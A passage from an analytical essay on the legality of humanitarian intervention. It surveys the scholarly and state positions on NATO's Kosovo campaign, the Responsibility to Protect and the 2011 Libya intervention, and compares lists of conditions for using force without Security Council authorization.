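The Kosovo Commission thought the campaign was illegal and wanted states to change the law. Other lawyers asked whether the campaign had already changed it. If enough other states accepted the breach, it might have started a new customary exception for humanitarian intervention. Some lawyers thought nothing had changed, while others claimed the exception already existed.

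### The case that nothing changed

Ian Brownlie, a British lawyer who represented Yugoslavia against the NATO states at the International Court, gave the strictest answer in evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos report that he surveyed what lawyers had written before Kosovo and found that only a minority believed in a right of humanitarian intervention. NATO's pilots flew at 15,000 feet, partly to avoid losses of their own, and Brownlie also thought that high-altitude bombing disqualified the mission as humanitarian.

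The text of the Charter supports Brownlie. Article 2(4) refers to territory and independence, but the drafting history shows that this reference was not meant to narrow the ban. Some lawyers still argue, as Belgium did, that a rescue which takes no territory falls outside the article. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in its first case, in 1949, after Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters without permission.

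The American lawyer Jonathan Charney also thought the campaign unlawful. In *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo* (1999) he described a "legal and moral dilemma" between the ban on force and the aim of stopping grave abuses. The campaign was "anticipatory" in that most of the killing came after the bombing began, so a rule based on Kosovo would let states use force to prevent atrocities they only expected. Such a rule would have the same weakness as preventive force, although NATO had better grounds for its forecast, after a year of killings and expulsions, than Israel had at Osirak.

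Christine Chinkin, another British lawyer, reached the same legal conclusion more reluctantly. Vidmar quotes her asking how she, as an advocate of human rights, could "resist the assertion of a moral imperative" to intervene against ethnic cleansing, whatever the Charter required. She still found nothing in Security Council Resolution 1244, adopted as the war ended, that made the bombing lawful in retrospect.

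### Simma's "thin red line"

The German jurist Bruno Simma, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, agreed that NATO needed the Council's authorization but thought it had come close to acting lawfully. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), he wrote that "only a thin red line separates NATO's action from international legality". He argued that NATO had linked its action as closely as it could to the Council's earlier resolutions and had tried to show that it was acting without the Council only as far as it had to.

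Simma was more worried about what NATO would do next. He could accept a breach of the law as a last resort, for reasons as convincing as those in Kosovo, but he thought a policy of such breaches would undermine the whole system of collective security. NATO was revising its strategy at the time, and he insisted that NATO's founding treaty made the alliance subordinate to the UN Charter. He wanted governments to spell out what made Kosovo distinctive so that other states would be less likely to copy NATO.

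This advice may not work. Vaughan Lowe warned the same parliamentary committee that if NATO called its campaign unique and denied that it was a precedent, other states would treat it as a precedent for using force whenever they could call their own circumstances unique. A list of distinctive factors might prevent that, but only if later interveners had to match them, which would turn the list into a rule about when states may use force.

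### Cassese and law made by breaking the law

Antonio Cassese, a former president of the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia, replied to Simma's article in the same issue of the *European Journal of International Law*. In *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, Cassese (1999) denied that the breach was small. He argued that other states that broke Article 2(4) had at least claimed self-defence, whereas NATO's members had offered no justification based on the Charter. He also saw no point in hoping that Kosovo would remain an exception, because little would stop powerful states from acting outside the Charter again once they had done so without censure.

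His Latin title means "law arises from a wrong", which reverses an old legal maxim. He argued that the breach might gradually produce a new customary rule, because states increasingly treated human rights as everyone's concern and the UN had already intervened in the internal conflicts of Somalia, Bosnia and Haiti. The new rule would stand beside self-defence as an exception to the ban on force. He proposed six conditions for it:

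- A government is committing or tolerating crimes against humanity that kill hundreds or thousands of people, or has collapsed and cannot stop them.
- The government has persistently refused to cooperate with international organizations or, if it has collapsed, will not let outsiders help.
- Disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Security Council from taking coercive action.
- Peaceful means have failed, as far as the urgency of the situation allowed anyone to try them.
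- A group of states acts, rather than one dominant power with its clients, and most UN members support the action or at least do not oppose it.
- The force is proportionate, serves only to stop the atrocities, and ends when they end.

The fifth condition is the hardest to establish, since it depends on what roughly 185 governments thought. Cassese believed that NATO had met it. The Council had rejected Russia's draft condemnation, and no state had asked for an immediate meeting of the General Assembly. But he wrote this during the war. Later that year he reviewed the matter again and concluded that it was "premature to maintain that a customary rule has emerged". In his follow-up he distinguished the belief that an action is necessary from *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits it. Many governments believed that acting in Kosovo was necessary, but a customary rule requires *opinio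 juris*.

### The case that the campaign was lawful

Christopher Greenwood, a London professor who had represented Britain at the International Court, gave the fullest defence of the campaign's legality. In *Humanitarian intervention* (2002), he conceded that neither self-defence nor Security Council authorization covered the bombing, but argued that customary law already permitted it, mainly because of two interventions in the early 1990s.

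In August 1990 West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war without authorization from the UN Security Council. It is unclear whether Liberia's president had consented. He controlled little of the country and was killed that September. The Council later commended the states' efforts. In 1991 the United States, Britain and other countries sent forces into northern Iraq to create "safe havens" for Kurdish refugees, and in 1992 American, British and French aircraft began to enforce a ban on Iraqi flights over the mainly Shiite south. The Council's Resolution 688 had condemned Iraq's repression but did not authorize force. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, said that international law "recognizes extreme humanitarian need", and few states apart from Iraq objected.

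Greenwood derived three conditions from this practice. There must be a humanitarian emergency involving large-scale loss of life, or an immediate threat of one, force must be the only practicable way to end or prevent it, and the Council must be unable to act. He answered the fear of abuse by pointing out that states also abuse the right of self-defence, yet nobody proposes to abolish it. He also thought it absurd to read the law as forbidding outsiders to stop another Holocaust because one permanent member would not lift its veto.

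He rejected the idea that the war was illegal but legitimate. He argued that if it is morally right to use force against such a catastrophe, the law should allow it. The ban on force is central to international law, so those who call the campaign unlawful are accusing NATO of an especially grave wrong and cannot then treat the breach as a technicality.

Two American lawyers reached the same conclusion by different arguments. Ruth Wedgwood relied more on the Security Council, reading its 1998 resolutions as implied permission to use force and the defeat of the Russian draft resolution as approval afterwards. Michael Reisman accepted that the Council should be the body to enforce human rights by military means, but argued that the legal requirement to save lives remains when the Council cannot act.

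The argument that the Security Council implicitly permitted force does not fit the record. When the Council adopted its resolutions in September and October 1998, Russia and China said that the resolutions did not authorize force, and Franchini and Tzanakopoulos found that no other member contradicted them. Reisman's argument is more appealing, but a law that forbids a government to massacre its people does not by itself permit other governments to bomb the country.

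Greenwood's argument is the strongest of the three because it relies on what states did. Iraq is his best example, since Britain openly claimed a legal right of humanitarian intervention there, but no other state that took part in the interventions he cites did so. Older examples have the same weakness, as Greenwood partly accepts. India relied mainly on self-defence when it intervened in East Pakistan in 1971, as did Tanzania and Vietnam when they overthrew murderous governments in Uganda and Cambodia in 1979.

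### What NATO governments claimed

If Kosovo created or confirmed an exception, the clearest evidence should come from the governments that did the bombing. Britain did claim a right to act, telling its allies in an October 1998 note that NATO could lawfully intervene without a Security Council resolution "on grounds of overwhelming humanitarian necessity". When the bombing began, its ambassador told the Council, "The action being taken is legal."

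The British claim was narrower than it sounds. In November 1998 a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Symons, told the House of Lords that there was "no general doctrine of humanitarian necessity in international law". She said only that states might, in exceptional cases, use limited force to support purposes the Security Council had already set. Greenwood's three conditions do not require force to support the Council's purposes.

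Belgium was the only other NATO member to clearly plead humanitarian intervention as a legal ground, which it did before the International Court in May 1999 after arguing that the Council's resolutions already provided an "unchallengeable basis" for the campaign. In September it told the General Assembly that Kosovo had been exceptional and should not be a precedent. The Netherlands came close to claiming a right to intervene. Its ambassador said in June that under "a generally accepted rule" no state may terrorize its own citizens, but this again describes a government's duty to its people and does not establish that other states may use force to uphold it.

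Most of the allies avoided the question. The United States told the Court that the campaign was justified by "a number of factors" and did not say whether any of them was enough. Italy's foreign minister admitted to parliament that the allies had no agreed legal basis for such missions. France relied on the Council's resolutions, and its foreign minister later called Kosovo an exception. Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, had told the Bundestag in October 1998 that "NATO's decision must not become a precedent".

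Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, described this vagueness as deliberate. He said in 2000 that many allies, including the United States, did not accept humanitarian intervention as a legal doctrine. By citing a unique combination of factors, they could intervene without creating a doctrine that might "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others".

These statements make it very hard to say that NATO's members established a new rule, since most took care not to claim that the law allowed the bombing. Lowe warned that governments can be wrong about the effect of their own acts. But, as with al-Kibar, other states could hardly accept a right that most of the attackers had not claimed.

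### What other governments said

The critics were much less guarded. Russia told the Security Council that NATO's use of force violated the Charter, and India called the campaign "unprovoked military aggression". On 25 March the Rio Group, a bloc of Latin American states, regretted that NATO had breached Article 53, the Charter's rule on regional organizations.

The Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, issued a milder statement on 9 April. It reaffirmed the sovereignty of all states and the Council's primary responsibility for peace, and called for an immediate end to "all hostilities". Franchini and Tzanakopoulos count this among the statements that condemned the bombing as unlawful. That is perhaps too strong, since the passages they quote do not mention NATO or say that anyone had broken the law.

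In September 1999, three months after the war, the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, a bloc of 132 mostly developing countries, explicitly rejected "the so-called right of humanitarian intervention". They said it had no basis in the UN Charter or in international law. The Non-Aligned Movement's ministers also rejected the right in April 2000. The two blocs had many members in common, but the Group of 77 alone made up about two-thirds of the UN.

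Greenwood knew that many non-aligned governments were reluctant to accept the principle. He argued that states' reactions to a concrete case are better evidence than their abstract statements. That is often true, because governments vote for many declarations that they later ignore. But the reactions to Kosovo mixed sympathy for the victims, dislike of Milošević and dependence on the United States, so it is hard to infer a legal opinion from them. The 1999 declaration addressed the legal question directly, soon after a war that had made foreign ministries think about it.

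### Why the failed condemnation was not approval

The 12 votes against Russia's draft resolution are the best evidence for Greenwood's view, but even he accepts that "non-condemnation is not the same as authorization". When a draft fails, the Council has decided nothing. If failure counted as approval, a permanent member could approve its own wars by vetoing any draft that condemned them.

This draft failed for lack of votes, not because of a veto, so the result is some evidence of the members' attitudes, but it does not show that they thought the bombing lawful. Malaysia complained that the text ignored Yugoslavia's responsibility for the crisis. Gabon had opposed the air strikes two days before it voted against condemning them. Argentina and Brazil voted against the draft one day after the Rio Group, to which both belonged, said NATO had breached the Charter. These governments seem to have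 thought the bombing unlawful, or at least wrong, but did not want to side with Milošević.

Resolution 1244 does not amount to approval of the bombing either. The Council often has to deal with situations that wars create, and it did so here by authorizing a NATO-led force in Kosovo. None of the states that spoke in the debate described the resolution as approving the bombing, and Russia and China repeated that the bombing had been unlawful.

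The International Court did not approve the campaign either. On 2 June 1999, when it refused Yugoslavia's requests for orders to stop the bombing, it said it was "profoundly concerned with the use of force in Yugoslavia", which raised "very serious issues of international law". It also warned both sides that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not they accept the Court's jurisdiction, but it made no finding against NATO.

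On the first day of the bombing, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that force may sometimes be "legitimate in the pursuit of peace", but that the Security Council should be involved in any decision to use it. In his annual report later that year, he wrote that enforcement without the Council's authorization "threatens the very core" of the security system built on the Charter.

On this evidence, Kosovo did not create an exception. An exception to the ban on force needs very wide acceptance, and probably the status of a peremptory norm. Only two of the acting states clearly claimed a right to intervene, and a majority of the world's governments rejected one. Greenwood's claim that the exception already existed in March 1999 is no better supported, since even Britain's allies did not accept it.

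### Whether "illegal but justified" can last

That leaves Simma's position, or something like it, as the best defence of NATO, but it may not be stable. Anthea Roberts argued in 2008 that calling a use of force illegal but justified is attractive in a single case but does not hold up over time. If states keep approving such breaches, their approval becomes the practice that creates a new exception. If the law stays the same while governments praise those who break it, the law loses authority. Vidmar tries to avoid the first result by treating approval as an excuse that does not count as practice. But this works only if governments say they are excusing a wrong, and hardly any did in 1999.

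The American scholar Louis Henkin thought that the law should continue to forbid states to intervene on their own judgment, but he saw Kosovo as a possible step towards collective intervention through the Security Council that a single veto could not stop. Formal amendment of the Charter was practically impossible, so he suggested that the permanent members might reach an informal understanding on the veto or simply refrain from using it. Either would let the Council act without giving every state a right to decide for itself when to intervene. It would also require Russia and China to give up the veto power they had just relied on to keep the Council from authorizing the war.

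Neither of Roberts's outcomes has fully come about. Britain still claims a right of humanitarian intervention, which its attorney general restated in January 2017, but it has persuaded few other governments. When the United States struck Syria that April after a chemical attack, most legal commentators called the strike plainly unlawful, while most governments were again vague about its legal basis. Most international lawyers still think the Kosovo campaign was unlawful, though a minority defend its legality. Roberts's second outcome, a loss of authority, is harder to measure, but Lowe's warning came true in 2014, when Russia cited Kosovo to justify its actions in Crimea.

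## The Responsibility to Protect and the Libya intervention of 2011

The Kosovo Commission had asked governments to close the gap between legality and legitimacy. Over the next five years, another independent commission and then a UN summit took up the problem and developed the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that states must protect their populations from mass atrocities and that the UN may act when a state manifestly fails to do so. Its main test came in Libya in 2011, where the Security Council authorized force, as it had not done in Kosovo.

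### From a right to a responsibility

The UN stood by during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In 1999 and 2000 Kofi Annan asked the General Assembly how states should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) to answer him. Its co-chairs were Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. The twelve members included Michael Ignatieff, who had also sat on the Kosovo Commission, and Klaus Naumann, a German general who had chaired NATO's military committee when the bombing of Yugoslavia began. The commission consulted over 200 people in twelve cities and published its report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, in 2001.

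The commission wanted governments to stop talking about a "right to intervene". It thought the phrase drew attention to the powers of the intervening states rather than the needs of people in danger, and left out the work of preventing crises and rebuilding afterwards. It also thought the phrase "loads the dice in favour of intervention", because anyone who objects sounds opposed to humanitarianism.

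The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect the population, and that other states acquire a fallback responsibility only if the government is unable or unwilling to protect its people, or is itself killing them. Treating intervention as a responsibility rather than a right widens the debate. If an army starts to massacre a minority, the debate covers not only whether the neighbours may send troops, but also why nobody sent mediators two years earlier and who will police the country after the troops leave.

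The commission admitted that the new wording did not settle who may decide to use force. It set conditions for military intervention, including last resort and a reasonable chance of success, and called the Security Council the best body to authorize it. It said the permanent members should agree not to veto such action unless their vital interests were at stake. If the Council failed to act, the commission said, the General Assembly could take up the matter under *Uniting for peace*, or a regional organization could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

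The commission was evasive about states that acted without the approval of any of these bodies. It thought governments would never agree on proposals that accepted such interventions as valid. Yet it warned the Council that in "conscience-shocking situations" concerned states "may not rule out other means". This reads as a prediction, but a government looking for permission could easily cite it. The commission said more firmly that permanent members that insist on keeping their own vetoes have a weaker claim to bypass another member's. This applies to the United States, Britain and France in 1999.

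### What states agreed in 2005

World leaders adopted a narrower version in September 2005, in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, usually called the World Summit Outcome. Under paragraph 138, each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The 2001 ICISS report had also included large-scale deaths caused by neglect or the collapse of a state. A famine caused by a government's incompetence may therefore fall within the 2001 report but outside the 2005 text, unless the government's conduct amounts to one of the four listed crimes.

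Paragraph 139 states that the international community "has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. On the use of force, states declare only that they "are prepared to take collective action". During the negotiations, the US ambassador, John Bolton, had objected to any text that would oblige Council members to support enforcement.

States are prepared to act only if peaceful means are inadequate and the national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their people. This is a stricter test than the commission's "unable or unwilling", since the failure has to be plain to others. States will decide "on a case-by-case basis", so action in one country creates no duty to act in the next. They will act "through the Security Council, in accordance with the Charter". The text leaves out the commission's proposal on the veto and its procedure for regional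 bodies to seek approval after acting.

Paragraph 139 does not expressly forbid action without the Council, a possibility Bolton had wanted to keep open, so a state could still argue that it describes one route without closing the others. But the same document repeats the ban on force in paragraph 77, and paragraph 79 declares the Charter's provisions "sufficient to address the full range of threats". A state that wants to act alone has to find legal permission elsewhere, and after Kosovo most governments denied that any existed.

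In 2009 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon arranged these commitments into three pillars, only the third of which can involve force. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect summarizes them as the state's own duty, other states' duty to help it, and timely collective action under the Charter if the state manifestly fails.

### The vote on Libya

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, broke out in Benghazi in February 2011. Security forces shot at demonstrators, and within days rebels held the city and much of the east. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and members of his family, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, but did not authorize force.

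Government troops then recaptured several towns and advanced on Benghazi. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March Gaddafi announced that his forces were coming that night and would show no mercy to those who resisted, though he offered to spare rebels who laid down their weapons.

The Council met the same evening for 55 minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told members that they had "perhaps only a matter of hours". The Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya and authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. It ruled out a foreign occupation force.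 The Council had never before authorized force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government.

That evening, the abstaining states identified most of the problems that arose later. Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be. India noted that the Council had very little clear information because it had not yet received a report from the UN's envoy. Brazil thought the text went beyond the Arab League's request and might do "more harm than good" to the people it was meant to protect. China said it had not used its veto out of respect for the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

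The resolution's preamble mentions the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population, but not the wider responsibility in paragraph 139. Even so, the Council's steps closely followed the 2005 text. It tried sanctions first and authorized force only after finding that Libya had ignored them.

### Did the mandate allow regime change?

French aircraft attacked government forces near Benghazi on 19 March, and NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power and that NATO had to continue its operations for as long as he remained. France acknowledged in June that it had dropped weapons to rebels. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck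 a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing the city of Sirte. Rebels captured him, and he died in their custody that day.

Those who think NATO exceeded its mandate point first to the resolution's purpose. States that had voted for it stressed on the night of the vote that they sought only to protect civilians, and the resolution's demand for a ceasefire is hard to reconcile with permission to help one side win. In April the African Union proposed a truce and talks. Gaddafi said he accepted, but the rebels refused any plan that left him in power, and NATO kept bombing. By the autumn the rebels were besieging Sirte, where many civilians supported Gaddafi and were in more danger from the rebels than from his army.

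Defenders of the campaign answer that "all necessary measures" is the broadest phrase the Council uses, and that the threat to civilians came from the government itself. Gaddafi announced ceasefires and did not keep them, and his forces shelled Misrata for weeks after NATO had saved Benghazi. If NATO had protected one city and then withdrawn, his army could have returned the following month. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* reports that Britain denied having adopted a policy of regime change and called its strikes on military sites entirely appropriate. Supporters of arming the rebels also pointed out that the authorization applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo in Resolution 1970.

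The defenders' argument is strong for the spring, when government artillery was firing into Misrata, but much weaker for Sirte. If protecting civilians requires defeating any government that might attack them again, every protection mandate against a hostile government permits its overthrow, and the states that abstained clearly did not think they had allowed that. Germany's ambassador did say on the night of the vote that Gaddafi and his associates "must relinquish power immediately", but Germany wanted to achieve this through sanctions and political pressure and refused to take part in the fighting.

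To the extent that NATO went beyond the resolution, it was using force without authorization, as it had in Kosovo. Other members of the Council had no practical way to stop it, because Resolution 1973 had no expiry date and France, Britain or the United States could have vetoed any attempt to end the mandate early. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution itself, but once they abstained, they had no real influence over the operation.

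### The threat to Benghazi and the aftermath

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Libya* (2016), a cross-party inquiry by British MPs, criticised both the case for intervention and its execution. In conclusions quoted by the South China Morning Post, the MPs found that the government "could not verify the actual threat to civilians", took parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value, and missed the militant Islamists among the rebels. They had heard from two specialists, George Joffé and Alison Pargeter, in a session published as the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), where fear of a massacre was judged "vastly overstated". Salon's *U.K. Parliament report details how NATO’s 2011 war in Libya* (2016) covers the dispute over whether Gaddafi's threat to hunt his enemies "house by house" referred to civilians or only to armed rebels.

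The British government replied that Gaddafi was unpredictable and "had the means and motivation to carry out his threats". The analyst H. A. Hellyer objected in The National that Libyans who lived through 2011, whichever side they took, would have found the committee's view of the danger peculiar. Gaddafi's record partly supports Hellyer. Guards at the Abu Salim prison in Tripoli are thought to have killed more than a thousand inmates in 1996, and a UN inquiry found that Gaddafi's forces committed crimes against humanity during the 2011 uprising.

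Nobody can establish what would have happened in Benghazi. Killings and arrests seem very likely had the city fallen, but slaughter on the scale of Rwanda does not. The committee is right that ministers did not know which to expect, but they had perhaps two days to find out, and underestimating the threat could have led to thousands of deaths. The decision to stop the column outside Benghazi is therefore easier to defend than what came next.

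The committee's criticism is stronger on that point. According to Counterfire, a left-wing campaign site that opposed the war, the MPs judged that the coalition had secured Benghazi within 24 hours. BusinessDay reports that they thought Britain then had "political options", including through Tony Blair's contacts with Gaddafi, and ignored them. In the committee's view, the campaign had drifted by the summer into "an opportunist policy of regime change" without a plan for governing Libya afterwards. When the government rejected much of this, the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a desire to protect civilians had driven the policy at first, but not that ministers had understood the implications. Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016) quotes him as saying these included "collapse of the state".

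Libya collapsed after the intervention. Militias refused to disarm, rival governments were fighting each other by 2014, and weapons from Gaddafi's stores reached insurgents in Mali. Fighters from Misrata drove all of the some 30,000 residents out of the town of Tawergha, accusing them of supporting Gaddafi. NATO's bombs killed relatively few civilians, and the UN inquiry confirmed 60 civilian deaths in the strikes it examined.

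The American political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2013 that the intervention made the war about six times longer and at least seven times deadlier. His figures assume that Gaddafi would have won within weeks and taken little revenge, which is the main point in dispute. Defenders of the intervention compare Libya with Syria, where no outside power stopped the government's early attacks on its opponents and hundreds of thousands of people died. That comparison is also doubtful, because Syria had a stronger army and allies willing to fight for it. There is better evidence for the breakdown of order after Gaddafi's fall than for either account of what would have happened without intervention. ICISS had warned in 2001 that states act irresponsibly if they intervene without the will to restore peace afterwards.

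### Syria and the principle today

On 4 October 2011, while NATO was still bombing Libya, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that condemned the Syrian government's repression and threatened to consider further measures. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. The following month Brazil proposed that the Council monitor more closely how states carry out mandates like the one for Libya.

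Libya gave Russia a good argument, but it probably does not explain all of Russia's vetoes. Syria was an ally that bought Russian arms and hosted a Russian naval base. In February 2012 Russia and China vetoed another draft resolution on Syria, although its sponsors had added a statement that nothing in it authorized military force. India and South Africa, which had shared the complaints about Libya, voted for that draft. Russia and China had also vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the Libya intervention. Libya most clearly affected the governments between the two camps, which had been willing to try a protection mandate once but became much more reluctant to trust the states that would carry it out.

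The responsibility to protect survived as a principle, and the Security Council still refers to it in resolutions, mostly to remind governments of their duties to their own people. In 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss it every year. More than 120 states, including Britain and France, have signed a pledge not to vote against credible action to stop mass atrocities, but Russia, China and the United States have not. The pledge resembles the restraint that ICISS asked for in 2001.

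At the General Assembly's debate in June 2025, twenty years after the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres described the Responsibility to Protect as a promise that governments had yet to fulfil. The text agreed in 2005 still stands in 2026, and it does not permit any state to use force when the Security Council will not authorize it.

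## Lists of conditions for unauthorized force, and their use in Syria

The text world leaders agreed on in 2005 offered no way around a Security Council veto. Others had already tried to provide one by listing conditions under which states might use force without the Council's approval. Cassese and Greenwood wrote such lists in legal arguments over Kosovo. Politicians and commissions wrote several more, and Britain relied on its own list when it bombed Syria in 2018.

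### Blair's questions and the Kosovo Commission's principles

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave the speech *The Blair Doctrine* (1999) to a Chicago business audience a month into the bombing of Yugoslavia. In it he suggested five questions for governments considering intervention abroad. Are we sure of our case? Have we exhausted diplomacy? Are there military operations we can sensibly undertake? Are we prepared for the long term? Do we have national interests involved? Blair said these were not "absolute tests". The war scholar Lawrence Freedman recalls in *How NATO support for military intervention came and went* (2019) that he supplied ideas for the speech at about two weeks' notice and was surprised to find them in it almost unchanged.

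Blair's questions mostly concern whether a war is wise, and the government that wants to fight answers all of them. He treated national interest as a reason to intervene, whereas a list from the Danish Institute of International Affairs includes the opposite condition, that the intervening states should be disinterested. Both positions have some merit, because a state with interests at stake is more likely to stay until the work is done, but more likely to have other motives for intervening.

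In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo wrote a stricter list to go with its verdict on the war. Any claim to legitimacy must satisfy three threshold principles. Civilians must be suffering from severe and sustained abuses or from the collapse of their state. Protecting them must be the overriding aim. The method must be reasonably calculated to end the catastrophe quickly, without punishing the target government. Eight contextual principles raise or lower the degree of legitimacy. They include a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, the failure of sanctions and other lesser measures, collective action, unusually strict observance of the laws of war, no territorial or economic goals, and enough money afterwards to rebuild the country.

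The two contextual principles that deal with the UN are weak. One allows states to intervene if a large majority of "a coalition of the willing" finds that a catastrophe is present or imminent. It applies after a veto, or when states reasonably expect one and an appeal to the General Assembly is impractical. But the members of such a coalition already want to act, so the majority is easy to obtain. The other principle requires that no principal organ of the UN condemn the intervention. Nobody can check that before the intervention starts, and a permanent member that takes part can veto condemnation by the Security Council.

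The Kosovo Commission knew that any list would be controversial. Participants at its Johannesburg seminar argued that a list would give powerful states more discretion to use force. Some important countries feared that a list would create a duty to intervene in every crisis that met its conditions.

### Lists for the Security Council

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), which introduced the Responsibility to Protect in 2001, set six conditions:

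- *Just cause*: large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing is happening or imminently likely.
- *Right intention*: the primary purpose is to halt or avert suffering, whatever other motives the intervening states have. ICISS thought this more likely when several states act together with clear support from the region and the victims.
- *Last resort*: there are reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would not have succeeded.
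- *Proportional means*: the force is the minimum needed to protect people.
- *Reasonable prospects*: the intervention has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.
- *Right authority*: the Security Council approves or, if it fails to act, the General Assembly or a regional organization does.

A government can convince itself that it meets the first five conditions without asking anyone, so right authority is the main check on it.

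ICISS warned the Council of two risks if it failed to act during a massacre. Without the discipline of UN authorization, states might intervene for the wrong reasons or without proper precautions. Or they might observe all the criteria and be seen around the world to succeed, which could do lasting damage to the UN's credibility.

In 2004 the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, appointed by Kofi Annan, proposed five "criteria of legitimacy" for the use of force. The threat must be serious, the purpose proper, force the last resort, the means proportional, and the consequences of action likely to be no worse than those of inaction. The panel wrote these criteria for the Security Council, so it did not need to list right authority separately. It wanted Council members to consider whether they should use force "as a matter of good conscience and good sense", not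 only whether the law allowed it. The criteria cover threats to both states and populations, so the Council could apply them to a weapons programme as well as a massacre.

The panel hoped shared criteria would help the Council agree and make states less likely to bypass it. A critique from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, called this "old-style Platonic idealism" because it ignored the incentives governments respond to.

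The 2005 summit left the criteria out. Bellamy (2008), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention*, thought that supporters of the Responsibility to Protect should not try to bring them back, because he saw little prospect of agreement and believed that their advocates overstated their usefulness. Many governments also suspected that the Responsibility to Protect was a "Trojan horse" for unilateral intervention, and a debate about when to use force was unlikely to reassure them.

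NATO's campaign in Libya revived the idea. In September 2011 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the General Assembly that the world heard little about "responsibility in protecting". According to *Brazil as a Norm Entrepreneur* (2013), a working paper from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, young Brazilian diplomats quickly turned the phrase into a concept note on "responsibility while protecting", which Brazil presented to the Security Council that November. In the note, the Brazilian government (2012) put prevention and peaceful means first. It required the Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly to authorize any use of force, and insisted that force must never do more harm than it was meant to prevent. It also asked the Council to monitor how states used their mandates. This was a sensible response to Libya, where the Council lost control of the operation once it had voted.

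Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired ICISS, supported Brazil's initiative. In *Statement by Gareth Evans at the February 2012 UN General Assembly* (Evans 2012), he urged governments to adopt the panel's criteria at least informally, and said the criteria need not institutionalize inaction.

### Britain's three conditions and Koh's test

Britain used a list for a different purpose. The UK government's *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (2013) presents humanitarian intervention as existing law and claims that Britain may use force without the Security Council under three conditions:

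- There is convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress that needs urgent relief.
- It is "objectively clear" that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
- The force is necessary and proportionate to the aim of relieving suffering, and strictly limited to that aim in time and scope.

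The government had used almost the same conditions during the Kosovo crisis, but the 2013 statement dropped Baroness Symons's requirement that force support only purposes the Council had already set.

The British list has no separate condition of right intention. The government may use force for "no other purpose" than relief, which restricts what its pilots may bomb, but it does not have to show that relief is its main motive or that the region and the victims support the intervention. The list also omits outside authority. Other states must accept the evidence of distress, but only the government that wants to act has to agree that force is the right response. The list has no separate condition of reasonable prospects either, so a government need not show that its strikes will probably work.

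Harold Koh, a Yale professor who had been the US State Department's chief lawyer until early 2013, published a more demanding test that autumn in Just Security's *Syria and the Law of Humanitarian Intervention*. The crisis must be disruptive enough that it would soon threaten the intervening states. A persistent veto must be blocking the Council, and the states must have exhausted other remedies. Their force must be limited, proportionate and genuinely humanitarian, demonstrably improve the situation, and end when the threat does. Their case is stronger if they act collectively, stop the use of banned weapons, or prevent atrocities.

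Koh called the phrase "illegal but legitimate" a "failure of lawyerly responsibility", because courts do not tell ambulance drivers who run red lights to save lives that they acted illegally. He proposed an "affirmative defense" that would make otherwise illegal conduct lawful, but it is unclear how this would work. He wrote that states meeting his test would not violate Article 2(4), but also that they would be claiming an exemption from wrongfulness after the event, which suggests there was a violation to exempt. He added that the final judgment would depend on what happened next, so a government could not be sure its action was lawful when it acted. The condition about a threat to the intervening states is also odd in a humanitarian test, since it seems to exclude a massacre that endangers nobody abroad.

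Koh's best argument is that a strict rule would prevent anyone from lawfully protecting the population of a permanent member from genocide. Other lawyers were not persuaded. Stahn (2013), in *On 'Humanitarian Intervention', 'Lawmaking' Moments and What the 'Law Ought to Be'*, advised against creating a new defence. Heller (2018), in *Koh, Trump, Obama*, shared Koh's anger at Russia's vetoes but not his wish to legalize unilateral intervention.

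The lists overlap a good deal in what they require, and differ most over who decides.

| List | Grave harm | Humanitarian or protective purpose | Last resort | Limited force | Likely to help | Who decides |
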